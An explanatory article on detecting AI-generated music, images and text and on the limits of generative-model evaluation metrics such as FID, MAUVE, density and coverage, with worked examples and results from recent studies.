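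Ordinary editing makes it harder to recognize real music. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected generated and edited versions of the same songs from YouTube, with the edited versions including remixes and slowed-down, compressed or pitch-shifted recordings. They trained a detector to tell the generated and edited versions apart and tested it on 15 songs outside its training set. Its balanced accuracy was 81% on whole videos. On ten-second clips, it labeled 28% of the clips from edited human recordings as generated.

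This test is harder than most because both kinds of video differ from the original song, so the detector can't succeed merely by noticing a change. But it covers only 97 videos, and the candidates came from searches for terms such as "AI cover" and "slowed", so uploaders may have mislabeled some.

How much a false positive rate matters depends on how common generated material is. Suppose a gallery receives 1,000 paintings, 50 of them generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, and uses the weakest detector in the study by Thakur and colleagues. At the rates they measured, it flags 21 of the generated pictures and 78 of the human ones, so about four out of five flags are false. The CLIP detector flags 28 generated pictures and about 2 human ones, so 6% of its flags are false. Both detectors miss more than 40% of the generated pictures.

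Thakur and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the use, and that a threshold suited to one use can do serious harm in another. A newsroom that checks every flagged photograph by hand can accept many false alarms to miss fewer generated images, while someone judging whether an artist really painted a picture needs a very low false positive rate.

### Estimating the share of generated text in a collection

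To estimate how much of a large collection of text comes from language models, researchers can use gaps far too small to identify any single text as generated.

Boggia summarizes two well-known estimates. Kobak and colleagues examined changes in word frequency in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on about 40% in some subfields. Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or substantially changed about 6% to 17% of the text in peer reviews at major AI conferences after the release of ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues applied their own measures to conference papers and reviews and also found that language model use was rising.

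The first estimate comes from excess vocabulary. Suppose the trend up to 2022 predicts that 1% of abstracts will contain the word "delve", but 6% do. Then about 5% of the abstracts contain it because of something new. If the cause is language models, they must have affected at least 5% of the abstracts, and probably more, because a model doesn't put "delve" into every abstract it edits. In a collection of a million abstracts, the sampling error of the 6% is only about 0.02 percentage points, so a much smaller excess would also be detectable.

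The second estimate models the collection as a mixture of human and generated text and finds the proportions that best fit its word frequencies. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of generated sentences and 2% of the sentences in the collection, then about a tenth of the sentences are generated. In practice, the method combines many words and needs reference samples of both kinds of text.

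Sampling error is small in both methods, and most of the uncertainty comes from their assumptions. A word can become fashionable for other reasons, and people who read a lot of generated text may start to use its vocabulary. Either would make the estimates too high. Newer models may favor different words from those in the reference samples, which would make a mixture estimate too low. Neither method distinguishes an author who had a model correct the grammar from one who had it write the whole abstract.

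## What evaluation metrics register and what they miss

Detectors can find a gap, but developers usually judge a new model by a few standard scores. Which of two models is better can depend on the score, because each score responds to different errors.

### Two generators of goldfish pictures

Suppose that 70% of real goldfish photographs are clear close-ups and 30% show murky tanks. Generator A produces 60% close-ups, 20% murky tanks and 20% garbled pictures. Generator B produces only good close-ups. An image network reduces each picture to one number: 10 for a close-up, 0 for a murky tank and −20 for a garbled picture.

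| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.23 nats | infinite |
| FID (lower is better) | 75 | 30 |
| Precision: generated pictures that resemble a real one | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage: real photographs that resemble a generated one | 100% | 70% |

Generator B scores better than A on FID and precision, although it leaves out nearly a third of the real photographs. A scores better on held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to real items it did not train on. One photograph of a murky tank in the test set is enough to rule out B by this measure, while A's garbled pictures lower its score only slightly. A person who sees one picture from each generator will usually prefer B's.

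### What FID compares

FID is short for Fréchet Inception distance. A program passes real and generated pictures through Inception, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, for each picture. It then computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The goldfish photographs have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4.6. Generator A has 2 and 11.7, which gives 25 + 50, and B has 10 and 0, which gives 9 + 21.

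The FID formula gives the exact distance between two Gaussian distributions, but real features need not be Gaussian. A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal odds has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard Gaussian, so the FID between them would be zero. A model could therefore replace two distinct kinds of picture with a continuous blend without worsening its FID. FID also needs many samples, usually 50,000 pictures, because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries.

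FID is a single number, so it does not show how generated pictures differ from real ones. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits it into contributions from different directions in feature space, comparing pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved an automatic score for single pictures but made FID worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID came from one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. The generated pictures were 0.58 standard deviations simpler than the photographs at 15 steps and 0.69 at 50.

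Lee and Kim conclude that FID is an unreliable measure of image quality. But in this case FID detected a real difference between the two collections of images, which a metric that scores images one at a time cannot do.

A metric's sensitivity also depends on the network that extracts its features. The usual video version of FID uses a network trained to recognize actions, and flicker hardly changes the score. Lee and Kim found that flicker contributes more to the distance when the features come from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on unlabeled video.

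### Checking FID against human judgment

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test of these scores in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models and paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether individual images were real. On the three datasets with larger images, none of the common Inception-based scores closely tracked the human error rate, which is the share of images that people misjudged. Diffusion models generally fooled people most often, but GANs often had better FID scores.

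Stein and colleagues attribute FID's disagreement with human judgments to the Inception network. In images of faces, the regions that affected FID most were usually outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely fixed the disagreement. Differences in variety did not explain it, since one GAN had a better FID than most diffusion models even though its images were less varied.

They also found that none of the scores reliably measured copying. On CIFAR-10, most models reproduced some training pictures almost exactly. Two scores meant to detect such copying gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training pictures with test pictures, which the models could not have copied. A generator that returned its training pictures would get an excellent FID.

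### When FID becomes the training goal

FID was long used only for evaluation, because computing it takes too many pictures for a single training step. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the features from earlier steps. After further training on FID, their best generators reached 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, the usual reference for FID. By this measure, the generated pictures are more like the training photographs than other real photographs are.

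Yang and colleagues then measured the same distance with five other networks. They divided each result by the distance for the real validation photographs, so those photographs score 1. The table shows the results for a generator with 118 million parameters.

| Network that computes the features | Before | After training on Inception | After training on Inception, SigLIP and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
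| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| MAE | 13.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 26.0 | 6.9 |
| CLIP | 23.3 | 21.1 | 9.8 |

Training on Inception alone removed the gap that FID measures but left most of the gap that CLIP and SigLIP measure. People still preferred real photographs to the best generated ones.

In a rough comparison from the same study, going from 118 million to 935 million parameters within this family of generators lowered the average of the six ratios from 13.7 to 6.9. Training the smallest model longer on the three networks lowered it to 3.5. This average overstates the benefit of the longer training because it includes those three networks, but the ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, also fell by more than half.

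Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, showed that FID can improve while pictures get visibly worse. They added the same noise pattern, chosen only to lower FID, to all of a generator's pictures. The noise was clearly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate run, they continued training a generator on Inception's features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance from real images fell by 29.4% when measured with Inception but rose by 8.5% when measured with CLIP.

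As long as nobody optimizes a score, a model with a better score is usually better in other ways too, because the same improvements affect both. Training on the score breaks this link because it also rewards changes that improve only the score. Choosing the guidance strength or stopping point that gives the lowest FID has a milder effect of the same kind. A score is therefore better evidence of a gap if nobody used it for training or selection. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a network that keeps learning to distinguish real from generated images, so the target changes as the generator improves.

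### MAUVE for text

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced the closest counterpart of FID for text. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then pools the human and generated texts and clusters those with similar numbers. The score compares how often human and generated texts fall into each cluster.

According to *GUARD* (2025), MAUVE combines two kinds of error, producing text that people would rarely write and leaving out text that people do write. Either error can make KL divergence infinite, so MAUVE compares the model's distribution and the human distribution each with a mixture of both. An equal mixture of real goldfish photographs and generator B's pictures is 85% close-ups and 15% murky tanks. The KL divergence from this mixture is 0.07 nats for the real photographs and 0.16 for B's pictures. MAUVE repeats the calculation with other mixing proportions and reports the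 area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for identical distributions.

MAUVE reflects some of the improvement that comes with scale. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, MAUVE scores rise with model size, and human raters also find text from larger models more humanlike. Scores fall as generated texts get longer, which is consistent with long texts losing coherence.

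The score also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as sample size. A small sample allows only a few broad clusters, which make two distributions look more alike. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranked the same generators with 128 and with 1,024 samples. On one collection of web text, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, and one model dropped from fourth to eighth place. *SOL* (2026) found that the score was still changing at 5,000 samples.

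MAUVE can also miss large errors. In the *SOL* experiments, replacing the beginning of each text with random tokens did not change the score when the features came from the last state of a model that reads from left to right. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five common networks for extracting features that by default read only the first 75 to 256 tokens, so a contradiction on the second page cannot affect the score. The same paper found that weaker networks gave the same generated texts higher scores. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026), which tested text generators on an artificial language with known probabilities, warns that MAUVE can improve while large errors in the distribution remain.

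### Density and coverage on data with known answers

Precision and density measure how realistic the generated items are, while recall and coverage measure how much of the variety in the real data they include. All four rely on distances between neighboring items. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these four and eight similar scores on artificial data, where the correct answer is known. Density passed 8 of the 14 checks on whether a score behaved sensibly, and coverage passed 5.

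Some of the failures involve flaws that generated data actually has. In one check, the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and were identical in many others. All twelve scores failed, probably because the identical dimensions masked the difference. A faint spectral peak in an otherwise good image is a similar case. In another check, one wide cluster replaced two separate ones, and all six diversity scores failed.

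The values are also hard to interpret on their own. Density should be about 1 for a perfect model, but it reached about 200 in some checks where the data were no better. Many scores still changed with data set size at around 10,000 items. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can show whether a model is good in absolute terms.

They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful, for example to compare two models. Their pass-or-fail verdicts can also change with the random seed. For this reason, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which proposes improved versions of both scores, got a different verdict in seven cases when it reran the published checks.

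### What finite samples can and cannot measure

There are some gaps that no score computed from samples can detect. Aiyer and colleagues call a measure evaluable if some procedure, given enough real samples, can reliably pick the better of two models. KL divergence is not evaluable. Their proof uses two models that agree on almost everything, except that the first gives document X a probability of one in a million and document Y almost zero, and the second does the reverse.

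Suppose the first model matches the real distribution exactly. A test set of 10,000 real documents then has a 99% chance of containing neither X nor Y, in which case both models give every test document the same probability. The second model's KL divergence can still be arbitrarily large if it gives X a low enough probability. A larger test set does not help, because the same argument works with a rarer document.

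Real language models are less extreme, because they rarely give any token a probability near zero. If a model never gives a token a probability below one in a trillion, its loss on a 1,000-token document is at most about 27,600 nats. A kind of text that makes up one in 10,000 such documents could then raise the average loss per document by as much as 2.8 nats, but a test set of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none of it.

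Limiting the penalty does not always make a measure evaluable. Aiyer and colleagues also examine the share of real items to which a model gives no more than, say, half their true probability. This measure is not evaluable either, because no finite sample can reliably distinguish an item at 49.9% of its true probability, which counts, from one at 50.1%, which does not. They can restore the guarantee only by assuming that no item is close to the cutoff and that every possible item has at least some minimum probability, which excludes very rare events.

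Averages have the same weakness if the quantity has no upper limit. The average length of an email is not evaluable, because one extremely long email in a million can change it by any amount. Capping the length makes the average evaluable.

Measures with bounded scores can be evaluated, but the precision depends on the measure. For a single yes-or-no property, 10,000 documents are enough to estimate the share that have it to within about one percentage point, and a million to within a tenth of a point. Total variation distance covers every possible yes-or-no property, and a procedure that uses it to choose between two models can guarantee only that its choice is at most about three times as far from the real distribution as the closer model. If the true distances are 0.10 and 0.25, it may choose the model at 0.25.

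A model with better held-out likelihood can still produce worse samples. Suppose model C matches real text, except that it gives 1% of documents a probability e^1,000 times too low. Its total variation distance from real text is only about 0.01, but its KL divergence is about 10 nats. Suppose model D produces junk half the time and matches real text otherwise. Its total variation distance is 0.5, but its KL divergence is only 0.69 nats, so D has the higher held-out likelihood.

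KL divergence can give a one-in-a-million document a lot of weight, but researchers can't measure it reliably from samples. They can measure the result of a yes-or-no test, but the document changes that result by at most one in a million. They can still check particular rare events by asking for them, as the tests of obscure facts do, but only events that somebody thought to ask about.

### Training on the output

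Another measure of the gap is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated data, which falls when the data lacks variety or has poor texture, as it did across the thirteen image models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also compared this accuracy with two standard scores for how well a picture matches its prompt. When the prompts were only category names, the models with the best prompt scores tended to produce the worst training data.

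This measure responds only to errors that matter for the classifier's task. It would also give a high score to a generator that copied its training photographs, since those are excellent training data.

Lin and colleagues measured the usefulness of generated scientific diagrams by counting those from which a question-answering model could answer every question about the content. They also computed FID against a separate set of real diagrams. Two of the systems in the table generate pictures directly, and the third writes a program that draws the diagram.

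| System | Diagrams with all questions answered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 43% | 77 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 73% | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing drawing code | 78% | 108 |

The system with the best FID was the least useful of the three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote and answered the questions, which may have favored the two Google systems. Still, FID cannot detect a missing wire in a circuit diagram.

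### Why human ratings level off

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) calls human judgment the gold standard for evaluating image models. It also notes that most studies of automatic diversity metrics never checked them against human judgment.

Human evaluators usually rate one item or choose between two. In the earlier example of posts with dashes, even a perfect judge can identify the source of a single post only 55% of the time, and 100 judgments are too few to distinguish that rate from guessing. Detecting the difference requires counting dashes across many posts.

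Once individual items look right, realism ratings can barely rise, however the collection as a whole changes. Preference ratings can keep rising, but they measure what people like. Generator B would score well on both, and no rater would notice that the murky tanks are missing.

### Whether an unnoticed gap matters

There is a good case for benchmarks and preference scores. Most people use a model to get a correct answer or a picture they like, and these scores measure that fairly directly. If listeners cannot hear the evenly spaced peaks in a song's spectrum, removing the peaks does not help them. Räisä and colleagues argue that researchers who can measure the quantity they care about should do so instead of relying on a score that only correlates with it. Yang and colleagues likewise say that their six-network average does not replace human evaluation.

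This defense is convincing for a single answer but weaker when people use the output as a collection. A recognizer trained on speech that is too clean does badly on real recordings, even if every sentence sounds excellent. A generator that leaves out rare accidents is useless for simulating them.

Benchmarks also cover only the uses their designers chose. Aiyer and colleagues point out that results on a fixed set of tasks provide little information about performance on other tasks. Comparing distributions is most valuable when nobody yet knows how the output will be used.

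### What a sound report of a gap contains

A sound report gives the distance between two real samples of the same size, as Nieth and colleagues' register study did. They also used the same kernel settings for every comparison within a register, because changing the kernel changes the distance even if the texts stay the same. Dividing by the real-to-real distance, as Yang and colleagues do, makes scores from different networks easier to compare, but the ratio can become unstable if that distance is very small.

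Papers should report the sample size with the result, because MAUVE, FID and the neighbor-based scores all change with it. They should also report the number of clusters, the network that computed the features, and the length of text that network reads. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends that papers state the sample size and settings for MAUVE.

Readers also need to know the sampling settings, the prompts and the stage of post-training. The register study measures the models' own probabilities, while the same test at a temperature of 0.5 would measure the combined effect of the model and the sampler. Both are legitimate, but readers cannot tell which one was measured if a report leaves out the temperature.

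An evaluation needs several unrelated statistics. For images, FID, a power spectrum and the accuracy of a trained classifier respond to different errors, but FID computed with two similar networks may miss the same errors both times. For text, word frequencies could be combined with grammatical counts and a measure of consistency over many pages. At least one statistic should be one that the developers did not use to train the model or choose its settings.
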